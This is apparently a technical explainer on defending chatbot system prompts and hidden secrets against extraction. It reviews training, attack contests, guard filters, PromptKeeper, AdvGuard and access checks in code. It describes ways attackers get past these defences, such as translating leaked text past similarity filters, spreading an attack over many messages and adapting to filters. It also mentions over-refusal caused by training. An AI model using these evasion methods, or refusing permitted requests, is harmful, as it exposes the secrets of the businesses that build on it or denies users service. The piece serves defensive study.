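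The model learned to refuse requests for the text of its system prompt but to answer harmless questions about the prompt, such as whether it allowed the model to browse the web. The researchers left attempts to extract passwords out of the training examples to see whether the training would carry over to them.

The training worked, at least partly. It made GPT-3.5 Turbo, now obsolete, more resistant to password extraction and improved its resistance to system prompt extraction by 63 percent. In the system prompt test, a reply counted as a leak if it contained more than half of the prompt's words. Wallace and colleagues also tried using the system prompt to explain the ranking of instructions, without any training. This worked far less well, though giving the trained model the explanation as well sometimes helped a little more.

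Training can teach a model to refuse too much. The trained GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse on innocent questions about its system prompt and on harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. The researchers expected little effect on ordinary use and acknowledged that determined attackers could probably still get through.

OpenAI later added a rank for developers between its own system messages and the user's messages, and the garden shop's instructions would now go there. Other researchers have tried to build the ranking into the model's input. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) describes a 2024 method that attaches a different numerical code to text from each rank, so that the model doesn't have to rely only on the markers between messages to tell the ranks apart.

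### Practising against an attacker

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, March 2026) describes the newer version of OpenAI's training, in which the model practises against an attacking model. Each exercise gives the model a simple rule from a higher-ranked source, such as never to reveal a PIN. The attacking model, which has no safety training, then writes a message to make it break the rule. The attacker can test several drafts and is told whether each one worked. A short program checks the final reply, and the model in training is rewarded for keeping the rule.

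The rules are simple so that a program can check them reliably. If another language model graded the responses, the model in training might learn to exploit the grader's mistakes instead of following the rules.

A model can also resist attacks in this exercise simply by refusing anything that mentions a password. Guo and colleagues therefore included cases where the higher-ranking message says that the password is not confidential, and counted a refusal in those cases as a failure. When they left these cases out, average resistance to attack rose slightly, from 94.1 to 95.7 percent, but the average score for handling permitted requests fell from 95 to 83 percent.

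They trained GPT-5-Mini in this way and tested it before and after. In the tests below, the instructions had the developer's rank, as a shop's would, and the figures show how often the model resisted:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Password attacks from the Gandalf game | 98% | 100% |
| Attacks from the Tensor Trust game | 76% | 91% |
| Attempts to get the answer to a maths problem out of a tutor | 97% | 99% |

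After the training, the model was not noticeably more likely to refuse permitted requests in the Tensor Trust test, but it was slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Graders preferred its answers to those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 71 percent of the time before the training and 66 percent afterwards.

### What the system cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's report on its own safety tests of the model, describes two relevant tests. In "system prompt extraction", a malicious user tries to get a secret that the system prompt tells the model to protect. In "phrase protection", the user tries to make the model say "access granted", which the system prompt forbids unless a secret condition is met. OpenAI noted that gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, did worse on these tests than its predecessor, and promised a fix.

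By 2026, OpenAI was using an automated attacker called GPT-Red to test whether a user could override higher-ranked instructions. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05 percent of these direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in results from August. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports 99.99 percent resistance, or about one success in 10,000 attacks, and describes the test as saturated.

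These results are very good, but the test covers attempts to override any higher-ranking instruction, and a model may be better at following some of those instructions than at keeping a secret. GPT-6 Astra was also trained against GPT-Red's approach. A human attacker, or a differently built automated one, might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses.

A defence also looks stronger when measured per attack than against an attacker who can try again. The GPT-6 Astra card, for example, reports that the model resisted 99.79 percent of indirect prompt injection attacks in OpenAI's own test. In a separate test by Gray Swan, which used attacks selected from its public contests, attackers had an estimated 8.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. The two tests used different attacks, so repetition explains only part of the gap.

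### What happens when people compete

Public contests show how people adapt after a chatbot refuses them. The largest is Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) describes seven levels with progressively tougher checks on the model's input and output. The original game ran on GPT-3.5. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) reports that more than a million people had played since May 2023 and sent over 40 million prompts and password guesses.

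Players need the correct password to move up a level, so the game automatically records which attacks worked. The totals count messages rather than winners, so they don't measure how strong the defences were. They do show that a great many people will attack a chatbot for fun, without a prize.

Tensor Trust, a game by researchers at UC Berkeley and other universities (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), is a better test of defensive prompts because players had no other defence. Each player had an imaginary bank account guarded by a language model. The player wrote instructions to go before and after whatever a visitor typed, and the model had to say "access granted" only if the visitor entered a secret code. Other players stole money by extracting the code or getting the model to say the words without it. A defence could not refuse everybody, because it had to let in anyone with the right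 code.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed the complete record of the game from June 2023 to February 2024. Players made 415,644 attacks on each other, and the defensive prompts stopped all but 7.9 percent of them. But players still broke into at least three quarters of the accounts they attacked (3,316 of 4,415).

Attacks also spread between players in the game, who could read every attack on their own account. Of the attacks that had beaten them, players used 10 percent against somebody else within a week, compared with 0.03 percent of similar attacks that were circulating but had not reached them. An attack on a well-known chatbot can spread in the same way, and most of the people who use it need not understand why it works.

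The third contest took place at SaTML 2024, a conference on machine learning security, with 163 registered teams. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a first phase in which teams protected a short secret in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. Besides writing a defensive prompt, they could add a filter written in ordinary code and another that used a language model. The organisers accepted 44 of 72 defences after checking that each chatbot could still do other tasks.

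In the second phase, teams attacked each other's defences. They could practise as much as they liked on copies with different secrets before making a limited number of scored attempts. They broke all 44 defences at least once, but only 4 percent of their 137,063 conversations succeeded. The dataset records 1,186 pairings of an attacking team and a defence, and the team eventually got the secret in 610 of them, or 51 percent.

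All three winning defences included fake secrets in the system prompt as decoys. These slowed some attackers, but the winning attackers learned to recognise and discard them. Longer conversations also helped attackers. About 15 percent of successful attack conversations contained four or more messages from the attacker, compared with 6 percent of failed ones.

The SaTML contest was a harsh test because attackers could rehearse on an exact copy of their target, which few real attackers can do. But the defenders had filters that many builders lack, and attackers had a reason to stop once they had one correct answer. The models in all these games are also obsolete, so the success rates are weak evidence about a chatbot built today.

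### Casual and persistent attackers

More recently, Guo and colleagues hired 127 remote workers in the United States to attack GPT-5-Mini before and after its extra training. Those who succeeded at a given task shared a bonus, usually $510. Some tasks tested whether the model would keep a password or PIN secret, and others whether it would follow rules such as avoiding certain words. The workers could refine their attacks as often as they liked.

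| Test | Successful attempts | Successes after repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor Trust, 2023–24 | 7.9% of attacks | At least 75% of attacked accounts |
| SaTML, 2024 | 4% of conversations | 44 of 44 defences |
| GPT-5-Mini before extra training | 1.5% of attempts | 36.2% of workers' tasks |
| GPT-5-Mini after extra training | 0.4% of attempts | 11.7% of workers' tasks |

The training helped. The workers made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 before the extra training, but succeeded about a third as often. Still, an 11.7 percent success rate is high if the secret is a password. Even before that training, GPT-5-Mini resisted 98 percent of the recorded Gandalf attacks, yet the workers beat it in more than a third of their tasks. The tasks were different, but the gap suggests that a good score against recorded attacks is weak evidence of safety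 against people who can adapt.

Attacking software can adapt too. Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against a fixed copy of the improved GPT-5-Mini, and its success rate started low but climbed during training. Few people would do this to learn a shop's discount rule, but someone might for a more valuable secret.

The strongest evidence that these defences work comes from the newest models. Serpa and colleagues failed to get a secret code out of 50 of the models they tested, even though an AI agent kept trying different kinds of attack. GPT-6 Astra's results also suggest that the defences work. A builder who uses such a model and adds a clear defensive prompt can reasonably expect most curious users to fail to extract the secret. That is a big change from 2023, when one of four experts got past a custom GPT's defensive prompt within ten queries, even with the code interpreter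 off.

A defensive prompt is also easy to repair. In Tensor Trust, when owners came back within a week of a break-in, they changed their defence 78 percent of the time. The success rate of similar attacks on that account then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other players' accounts. Those owners could read the successful attack. A company that logs its chatbot's conversations can do the same, but the builder of a custom GPT can't see users' conversations and may never learn that the prompt needs repair.

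## Do filters around the chatbot stop leaks?

A company that runs its own chatbot can add filters, so that a secret leaks only if both the model and the filters fail. It can check each message before it reaches the model, each reply before it reaches the user, and how a user's messages develop over time. Filters in all three places stop most of the attacks in published tests. But each filter covers only part of the exchange, and when attacks are rare, most of its alarms will probably be false.

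### Checking the message

A filter on incoming messages is usually a guard model that has learned from examples of attacks and harmless messages. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one, Meta's Llama Guard. The builder supplies a list of forbidden categories, and Llama Guard checks whether a message or reply falls into any of them. Its results are not guaranteed to be correct, because they depend on how well the model understands the categories.

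If the filter recognises an attack, the message never reaches the model, so the model can't leak anything in response. But the filter normally checks only the message, without access to the secret or the reply the model will give. A customer might ask the garden shop's assistant an ordinary question, such as how it can help people save money, and the assistant might answer by describing the discount rule.

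*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a recent independent comparison, tested 33 commercial and open systems from 17 developers. Some were specialised guard models, and others were general models, such as GPT-5.4, that the researchers simply asked whether a text was harmful. None of the three researchers works for a company that sells guardrails.

Two specialised guards did best at detecting prompt injection. PIGuard, an open model, caught 92.1 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of the harmless messages. Lakera Guard, a commercial service, caught 95.6 percent but wrongly flagged 14.4 percent. No general model caught more than 69.2 percent, though they might have done better if the researchers had asked them to detect injection instead of harm.

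The results for jailbreaks were quite different:

| System | Type | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 77.7% | 14.4% |

Lakera Guard did very badly in the last column, which covers harmless requests that the researchers had disguised as jailbreaks. Few real customers write like that, and a shop might be happy to block those who do. The figures suggest that specialised guards react more to the form of an attack than to its purpose. If so, they may miss a request for a secret that looks like an ordinary question.

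An earlier version of the benchmark, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), found that general models consistently beat five commercial filters. The new results are more mixed, and specialised guards are also much faster. But BELLS-O did not test prompt extraction specifically, multi-message attacks or real traffic, so even its injection results are only a rough guide for builders protecting a secret.

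Guards may also do worse against unfamiliar attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research in which standard tests inflated a common accuracy score by several points compared with tests on messages from a collection the detector had not been trained on.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, give the filter information from the protected model itself. Their software, LeakGauge, adds a fixed sentence after the user's message, announcing that the chatbot will reveal its system prompt. LeakGauge then reads the probability the model assigns to each word of that sentence, without having the model write anything, and a tiny neural network turns these probabilities into a risk score. The idea is that an attack measurably pushes the model towards disclosure, even if the model would go on to refuse.

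The researchers tried this on 11 open models, including the very large Kimi K3. In at least 94 percent of cases, a random attack that was new to LeakGauge scored higher than a random harmless message. The check added about 10 milliseconds on a small model. However, the harmless messages in the system prompt tests were general knowledge questions, which look little like attacks. A customer's request for the shop's assistant to translate its last answer would be harder to tell from an attack.

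### Checking the reply

A filter on replies can compare what the model wrote with the secret itself, so it can catch a leak however the user obtained it, including through an innocent question. Reading the user's message and the reply together also helps to avoid false alarms. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak guardrails, found that the same guard wrongly flagged far fewer conversations when it read both than when it read only the message.

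The simplest output filter blocks any reply that shares a run of words with the system prompt. This works well against copying but not against rewording, as the testers of NeMo Guardrails found with their detectors for invented social security numbers. If the shop's assistant explains the discount rule in French, the filter misses it because the reply gives the whole rule in hardly any of the original words.

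Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, tested a wording filter against two automated attacks on four small models. Without a defence, the attacks recovered between 73 and 95 percent of the prompts exactly. The filter cut this to between 0 and 19 percent. But the extracted texts still scored between 0.33 and 0.63 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. Much of the content evidently still leaked in other words.

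The obvious improvement is to compare meanings. The output filter in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) blocks any reply whose cosine similarity to the system prompt exceeds a set limit. Its designers chose a strict limit, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer leaks.

A similarity filter helps only if the model that converts the texts into numbers captures their meaning. In *PromptKeeper*, Jiang, Jin and He (2024) tried a filter whose conversion model had learned mainly from English. A French translation of an English system prompt looked unrelated to the original, so the filter let it through. A better conversion model would fix that fault but might not help with a small secret, because a long reply about shears that mentions "15 percent" once is not very similar to the system prompt as a whole.

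### PromptKeeper's statistical test

Jiang and colleagues' own defence, PromptKeeper, avoids comparing the two texts. It starts from the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of its reply when it has the system prompt in front of it. Call this number M. Before launch, the builder collects typical values of M for replies that the model wrote with the system prompt and for replies that it wrote without it. For each new reply, the software then calculates

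Λ = (how common this M is among replies written with the prompt) / (how common it is among replies written without it).

A high Λ suggests that the reply draws on the system prompt, even if reworded or translated, so PromptKeeper flags it. In the main tests, the researchers chose a cutoff meant to miss at most 5 percent of leaks.

When PromptKeeper flags a reply, it has the model answer again using a generic system prompt of similar length, so that the user sees an ordinary reply instead of a refusal. A refusal can itself reveal information. If the shop's filter blocked only replies that contained the true discount, a user could find the number by guessing until a reply was blocked. In a small demonstration, Jiang and colleagues used this method to recover the approximate word limit in an email assistant's instructions.

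The main test used 79 system prompts from real custom GPTs. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The figures show how similar in meaning the attacker's text was to the real prompt, with 100 as a perfect match:

| Defence | Requests meant to extract the prompt | Ordinary questions about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| Filter on messages | 89.3 | 90.9 |
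| Similarity filter on replies | 78.7 | 89.1 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 85.0 |
| No system prompt to leak | 73.2 | 83.0 |

The last row is the floor, since even a text unrelated to the secret scores 73 or 83 on this measure. Against extraction requests, PromptKeeper did about as well as having no secret at all. The message filter, in which GPT-3.5 rewrote suspicious requests, barely helped. It made no difference when a separate program reconstructed the prompt from ordinary questions, because those questions contained nothing suspicious.

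A more basic problem for PromptKeeper is that a system prompt is supposed to influence the replies. When the shop's assistant correctly gives a customer 15 percent off, its reply depends on the discount rule. PromptKeeper might flag that reply and replace it with one generated without the rule. The builder can loosen the cutoff to keep more replies intact, but this protects the prompt less well.

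The method also needs the probability of every token in a reply, which companies selling access to closed models often don't provide. It suits a fixed system prompt better than retrieved documents, because the typical values of M must be recalculated whenever the hidden text changes. Jiang and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards.

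Output filters cannot catch every leak, even in principle. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* that a reply can carry a statistical trace of a secret it neither states nor implies, although reading the trace required a copy of the model.

### When the checker has the same weaknesses

A second filter helps most when it misses different attacks from the first. If two filters each miss 5 percent of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, one attack in 400 gets past both. If they miss the same attacks, one in 20 still gets through, as with a single filter.

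Guard models are often language models trained on text similar to that used for the chatbot they protect, so wording that misleads the chatbot may also mislead the guard. The layered framework mentioned above uses the same conversion model in its checks on messages and replies. This saves memory, but text the conversion model misjudges could get past both checks.

When Waibl and colleagues disguised harmful requests visually, 17 of 19 guards caught fewer than half of them, and the median guard caught 11.6 percent. A company that combined several of these guards would still have been poorly protected against that disguise.

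A guard's test score can also be misleading if the guard is related to a model that wrote some of the test samples. A small guard from the French company Mistral at first scored about 97 percent in BELLS-O, where a model based on one of Mistral's had written some of the harmful samples. After the researchers had those samples reworded, the guard's score fell to 94 percent, while no other system's score changed much.

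But a guard that reads an attack does not necessarily fall for it. *SoK* tested guards built on language models with 203 prompt injections, and none stopped the guards from working, although the guards recognised only a modest share of them as attacks. The injections came from a public collection, however, and an attacker who knew about a particular guard could write one aimed at it.

### AdvGuard and the stream of queries

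An attacker can also spread an extraction over many messages, none of which looks suspicious by itself. AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues published in October 2026, looks for the pattern across those messages.

AdvGuard sits between users and the model. It can read every message in order and match each to its session, but has no access to the replies, the system prompt or the model's internals. A company can therefore put it in front of any commercial model. But it can only detect behaviour that resembles extraction, and cannot determine whether anything has leaked. Its designers assume that the attacker can read replies and refusals, adjust to them and mix attacks with ordinary questions, but cannot bypass AdvGuard or tamper with it.

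AdvGuard first uses a classifier to score each message from 0 to 1 on how closely it resembles an extraction attempt, and can block messages that score above 0.8. It then compares each message that gets through with earlier ones and links it to the most similar one if their similarity exceeds a threshold. The designers set this threshold using 10,000 harmless queries so that unrelated questions usually stay unlinked. A user who keeps rewording the same request gradually builds a large cluster of linked messages.

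A cluster's score is the sum of the similarities along its links, so five messages joined by four links of 0.8 score 3.2. Once a cluster contains 30 messages, AdvGuard uses a standard outlier test to check whether its score is unusually high compared with other clusters.

Someone polishing a job application also sends many similar messages, so a high score does not prove an attack. A small neural network therefore examines the strength of the links and the shape of the cluster, such as a chain or branches from one central message. If the network classifies the cluster as an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

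Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks with harmless messages from public collections, usually at a ratio of one to nine:

| Test | Attack messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of attack, each mixed with unrelated questions | 91.1–100% | 0–3.4% |
| Attacks mixed with ordinary conversations | 100% | 1.3–3.4% |
| Several kinds of attack at once, mixed with conversations | 98.0–99.1% | 0.1–3.4% |
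| Message classifier alone, unrelated questions | 95.0–99.7% | 0–1.2% |
| Message classifier alone, conversations | 69% | 1.9–18.3% |

AdvGuard's lead over other guards was largest against LeakAgent, an attack in which a specially trained AI model writes the queries. AdvGuard caught 94 to 99.5 percent of these queries, compared with about 72 percent for LLM Guard and 35 percent for PromptGuard, two open guards that judge each message separately. When the researchers left one kind of attack out of the training, the neural network still recognised at least 99.9 percent of the clusters from that kind.

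In a further test with AdvGuard between the target models and two attacks that adjust to the models' replies, exact recovery of the system prompt fell to 1 percent or less. AdvGuard added an average of 33 milliseconds per message, a delay that a customer would not notice.

The results are impressive, but the tests favoured AdvGuard in several ways. One of the attacks was PLeak, which Hui and colleagues used against chatbots on Poe. It finds effective wording by trying candidate messages on a substitute model. In their detection tests, Nayan and colleagues sent all the candidates from such searches to the protected chatbot. A real attacker could run the search elsewhere and send only the finished messages, leaving far fewer to detect.

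Many attacks also end long before a cluster reaches 30 messages. The experts who attacked custom GPTs in 2023 had at most ten queries per target. AdvGuard would have had to rely on its message classifier alone to stop them, and that classifier caught nearly all attacks in one set of tests and 69 percent in another.

The target models were small and mostly dated, going back to GPT-2, and all the messages were in English. The researchers also built the test streams themselves. *CivicShield* (2026), which describes another defence that tracks whole conversations, found that its own test scenarios overstated detection rates by 5 to 23 percentage points compared with public benchmarks.

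AdvGuard's designers exclude several channels altogether:

- instructions hidden in retrieved documents or tool results
- attackers who work together through several accounts or separate sessions
- leaks through the model's internals or through side channels
- attackers who have the model's weights or can interfere with its training
- break-ins to the company's own systems

The exclusion of separate accounts matters most when ordinary users try to extract the prompt. If fifty customers each try once to learn the shop's discount rule, no cluster forms in any of their sessions. AdvGuard also clears its records at intervals, for example every 24 hours, so a patient attacker can start again the next day.

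### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the shop's assistant receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks, and a filter catches 95 percent of attacks but wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages. The filter flags 95 attacks and 999 of the 99,900 harmless messages, so only about 9 percent of its 1,094 alarms are real.

In general, if a is the share of messages that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless messages that it flags, then

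share of alarms that are real = ad / (ad + (1 − a)f).

The result depends heavily on a, which a company usually doesn't know. The table keeps d at 95 percent and varies the other two:

| Attacks per 100,000 messages | Harmless messages flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 100 | 3.4% | 95 | 3,397 | 3% |
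| 10,000 | 1% | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |

A false alarm rate of 1 percent is realistic. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates from 0.1 to 2.2 percent for four guards on harmless prompts. The 3.4 percent in the table is the highest rate in AdvGuard's main tests. The last row uses the mix of messages from those tests, where one in ten was an attack. The same filter looks excellent with that mix but poor with the messages on the shop's website.

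A filter that blocks messages automatically may wrongly refuse 999 customers. A false alarm from AdvGuard's graph check is harsher, because it ends the session. If employees review the alarms instead, they must read more than ten harmless messages for every attack, and they may stop reading carefully.

The shop could make the filter less sensitive, but then it would miss more attacks. *TRACE* (2026), a test of 18 guard models, found that some blocked large amounts of safe content while others often let unsafe content through, with only a few in between.

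A second check on the flagged messages can help. Suppose a slower filter examines all 1,094, catches 95 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. About 90 attacks and 100 false alarms would remain, which one person could review in an afternoon. This assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes, which may not be true if they are built on similar models.

### Attackers who adapt

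*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, including filters, and found that attackers could get past every one by adapting to it, usually with success rates above 90 percent.

That rules out relying on a filter alone to protect a valuable secret, but Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful within limits, because they are easy to add and stop some unskilled or opportunistic attackers. Most people who try to trick a shop's assistant will give up after a few refusals. The rest have to send more messages, which takes more time and gives the company more chances to notice them.

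A company can also log the messages its filters block. It can then see what people are trying to extract, suspend the accounts of users who keep trying, or change the discount before anyone discovers it.

Logs of blocked messages don't show the attacks that got through, so a company also needs to examine some of the traffic that wasn't blocked. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes how the security company Sangfor did this with its own guard model. From April to June 2026, a monitoring system looked for threats that had got past the guard. Sangfor selected six, including three new jailbreak techniques, and used them to train later versions of the guard.

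## Can the secret be kept out of the model's reach?

Defensive prompts, training and filters all make a chatbot less likely to reveal a secret it has been given. Withholding the secret from the model gives a stronger guarantee, because no request can extract a wholesale price that the model never received. This works very well for passwords and personal records, but less well for instructions, which the model has to receive in some form to follow.

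### OWASP's advice

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* tells builders not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. If a prompt containing a database password leaks, OWASP considers the underlying mistake to be putting the password there. Likewise, if a prompt lists what each user may do, the underlying mistake is relying on the model to enforce those permissions.

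The 2026 edition widened this entry to all hidden context and moved it down one place. It now ranks eighth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. A vote of practitioners determines three quarters of the ranking and 7,714 recorded incidents determine the rest, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

Invicti quotes the new edition's blunter advice, which tells builders to assume that users can discover the hidden context and that "any contents of the context should not be considered a secret". OWASP (2026) announced the list with a statement from its founder, Steve Wilson. He assumes that someone will sometimes fool AI systems, so he wants enforceable controls on what they can access. For the garden shop, this means writing the system prompt and choosing the documents as if every customer could read them.

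OWASP gives the example of a bank whose system prompt says that customers can transfer at most $5,000 a day, and warns that someone who learns the limit could get round it. This is a danger only if the model enforces the limit. If the bank's payment software checks every transfer, a customer gains nothing by knowing the limit.

### Keys and private files

Passwords and keys for other software are the easiest secrets to remove. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a page by a security training company, describes an attacker who finds a key in a system prompt or tool description and uses it to enter the connected service. The model doesn't need the key, because when the garden shop's assistant sends a request to look up order 4417, the shop's software can add the key before passing the request on. Customers won't notice any difference. The shop should also replace any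 key that has been in a prompt, since it can't know who has copied it.

Files take more judgement. The assistant may need product names and delivery times from the supplier list but not the wholesale prices, so the shop can delete the price column before uploading the file. Hiding the column is not enough, because the prices would still be in the file.

Deleting the column is more reliable than running a PII detector over the results, because someone who knows what the column means removes it once, while a detector has to recognise every number each time. Deletion also protects against faults in the platform. Yan and colleagues recovered complete knowledge files from ChatGPT's network traffic, but data that builders had deleted before uploading could not have been in those files.

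The repair manual is harder to keep out of reach because the assistant's answers depend on it. The shop could upload only the chapters on tools it sells and limit how many passages one customer can retrieve in a day. SecureFlag recommends rate limits to slow down people who probe for hidden context, and they would also slow down someone copying the manual page by page.

### Checking access in ordinary code

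The shop can't delete its order records either, but the lookup tool's code should run the same account check as the shop's website before returning a record, rather than return any order whose number the model supplies. A customer who asks about someone else's order, such as 4418, then gets an error, and the model never receives the address.

The customer's identity must come from the login, not the conversation. If the model supplied the account number, a customer could prompt it to supply somebody else's. In SecureFlag's example, a support chatbot's system prompt contains a code for premium customers, and an attacker extracts the code and uses it to pose as one of them. If the company's software took each customer's status from their account instead, the code would be useless.

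OWASP says checks like these must happen outside the model, in a system that is deterministic and auditable. The same request from the same account then always gets the same answer, and a programmer can find out why.

Documents need a similar check. Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10*, a guide from a cloud security company, points out that standard chatbot interfaces don't carry document permissions over to the database they search. A company has to attach the permissions to each document and apply them before the search ranks the results. If the search picked the five closest passages and then discarded the forbidden ones, an employee might get nothing, even if the sixth passage answered the question and they were allowed to read it.

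Code can also handle part of a business rule. The garden shop could replace the 15 percent in its system prompt with a small program that receives the competitor's price and returns a discount. The prompt would still need instructions for when to call the program, so extracting it would reveal that competitors' lower prices affect the discount. But a customer could no longer get 40 percent off by persuading the assistant, provided the checkout takes the discount from the program and not from the model's reply.

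Finally, the builder can switch off tools that the chatbot doesn't need, such as one that changes addresses or issues refunds when the chatbot only reports on deliveries. SecureFlag advises exposing only the tools and parameters that each task requires, and OWASP recommends separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access. Disabling the code interpreter made custom GPTs' system prompts harder to extract in 2023, although short files still leaked.

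### A staff assistant, before and after

Suppose a company with 400 employees has an assistant that answers questions about pay and leave. At first, the software puts the whole staff table into the context window, and the system prompt tells the model to discuss only the row of the person asking. Every conversation therefore contains all 400 salaries, and that instruction is the only protection for the other 399.

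In the new design, an employee logs in through the company's usual system, which gives the software her employee number, 212. She asks how much leave she has left. The model calls a tool named "get my record", which has no field for an employee number, so the model has no means of asking for a colleague's. The software takes 212 from the login and puts it into a fixed database query:

`SELECT leave_days, salary, start_date FROM staff WHERE employee_number = ?`

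The database returns three values from one row. The software adds them to the context window, and the model answers. The query leaves out her home address and bank details because the assistant's job doesn't require them.

| What a fully successful extraction yields | Whole table in the context | One record through an access check |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt | Yes | Yes |
| The employee's own record | Every column | Three values she is entitled to see |
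| Other employees' records | Up to 399 | None |

The model in the new design is just as easy to fool, but even 50 successful attempts would not expose a colleague's salary. Someone who kept trying against the old assistant would probably see one eventually. Robust Intelligence similarly concluded in 2023 that the chatbot in its employee-table test should never have had the private data.

The redesign relies on a sound login and a sound query. A stolen password still exposes one person's record, and a programming mistake could expose everyone's. The software must also start each employee's conversation with an empty context, or one person's salary could turn up in the next person's. These problems are familiar in ordinary software, though, and programmers know how to test for them.

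People with wide access remain a difficulty. A personnel officer may be entitled to see all 400 records, so an assistant acting for her can fetch them too. Instructions hidden in a job applicant's CV could then try to make the assistant send the records elsewhere. The company can reduce the danger by having the tool return one record at a time and preventing the assistant from sending messages outside the company.

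The main drawback is that the assistant can answer fewer questions. With the whole table, it could answer any question the table covered, such as who else in accounts was away next Friday or what an employee's department earned on average. The company can restore the first of these with a second tool that returns only information all staff may see, but a programmer has to build each such tool.

Averages can reveal individual salaries. If a department has two people, their average salary is 52,000 and one of them earns 50,000, she can work out that the other earns 2 × 52,000 − 50,000 = 54,000. Averages for larger groups can also reveal a salary when someone leaves. If six people earn 50,000 on average, one leaves and the other five average 49,000, the person who left earned 300,000 − 245,000 = 55,000. The company could refuse to give averages for small groups and round the rest, which would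 make these calculations less precise, or it could leave averages out altogether.

### Replacing the instructions with numbers

An access check can do little to protect the instructions themselves, because the same text has to go into every user's conversation to guide the model's behaviour. Some researchers have therefore tried to keep the effect of a system prompt without its readable text.

Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, propose replacing the system prompt with lists of numbers that don't stand for any token. A language model first looks up each token in a table that turns it into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and does all its further calculations on those numbers. The calculations work equally well on lists that aren't in the table.

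To find suitable numbers, the software starts with random ones and adjusts them repeatedly until the model answers sample questions as it would with the real prompt. If s is the original prompt, s′ the replacement and u a sample question, the aim is to

minimise ℓ(s, s′, u), summed over all the sample questions u,

where ℓ measures how different the two answers are. It has two parts. Cross-entropy is high when the replacement makes the words of the original answer unlikely. Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probabilities that the model gives to all possible next tokens, including those it doesn't choose.

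Pape and colleagues also tried a version made of ordinary tokens, which builders could paste in anywhere. It preserved the model's behaviour fairly well but didn't hide the secret. The scrambled form of an instruction to use a pirate accent was mostly gibberish but still contained the words "Speak pirate tone". Penalising readable text made the model's answers less like the originals. The researchers concluded that an attacker could reconstruct the prompt from this version, and they considered the embeddings more promising.

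They tested the embeddings on Llama 3.1 8B, using 640 samples to find the embeddings' values and another 160 to check the result. The table shows how similar in meaning the answers were to those produced with the original prompt, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column compares answers from the original prompt with each other, since the model's randomness makes them vary.

| Test | No system prompt | Obfuscated embeddings | Original prompt, run again |
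|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions in a given style | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Summarising news in a given style | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Prompt from a real custom GPT | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Oddly, the replacement seems to match the original better than the original matches itself. Pape and colleagues suggest that this may be chance, or that embeddings produce more consistent answers. How they chose the scores could also explain it. For the token version, they reported the best value that each measure reached at any point in the search. If they did the same here, the middle column somewhat overstates the match. The replacement still does clearly better than no prompt.

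For the extraction test, the researchers used the 105 requests that Zhang and colleagues had collected. On average, between 2.5 and 18 of these obtained the full ordinary prompt, depending on the style, but none obtained the full obfuscated one. When the researchers counted any reply with half of the prompt's words, they found one match, a false positive caused by the word "poetic".

This is a good result against requests for the text, but the prompts in this test were only about ten tokens long and mostly set a manner of speaking. An instruction to talk like a pirate, for example, can mostly be guessed from the replies. The researchers used the longer custom GPT prompt, from a chatbot with an anime persona, to test whether the behaviour survived, not whether an attacker could recover the text.

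A conditional rule like the garden shop's discount would be a harder test. The search preserves only the behaviour that the sample questions bring out. If none of the samples mentions a lower price elsewhere, the replacement could lose the discount rule without affecting the score. The shop would need samples for every rule, including some where the rule nearly applies but doesn't.

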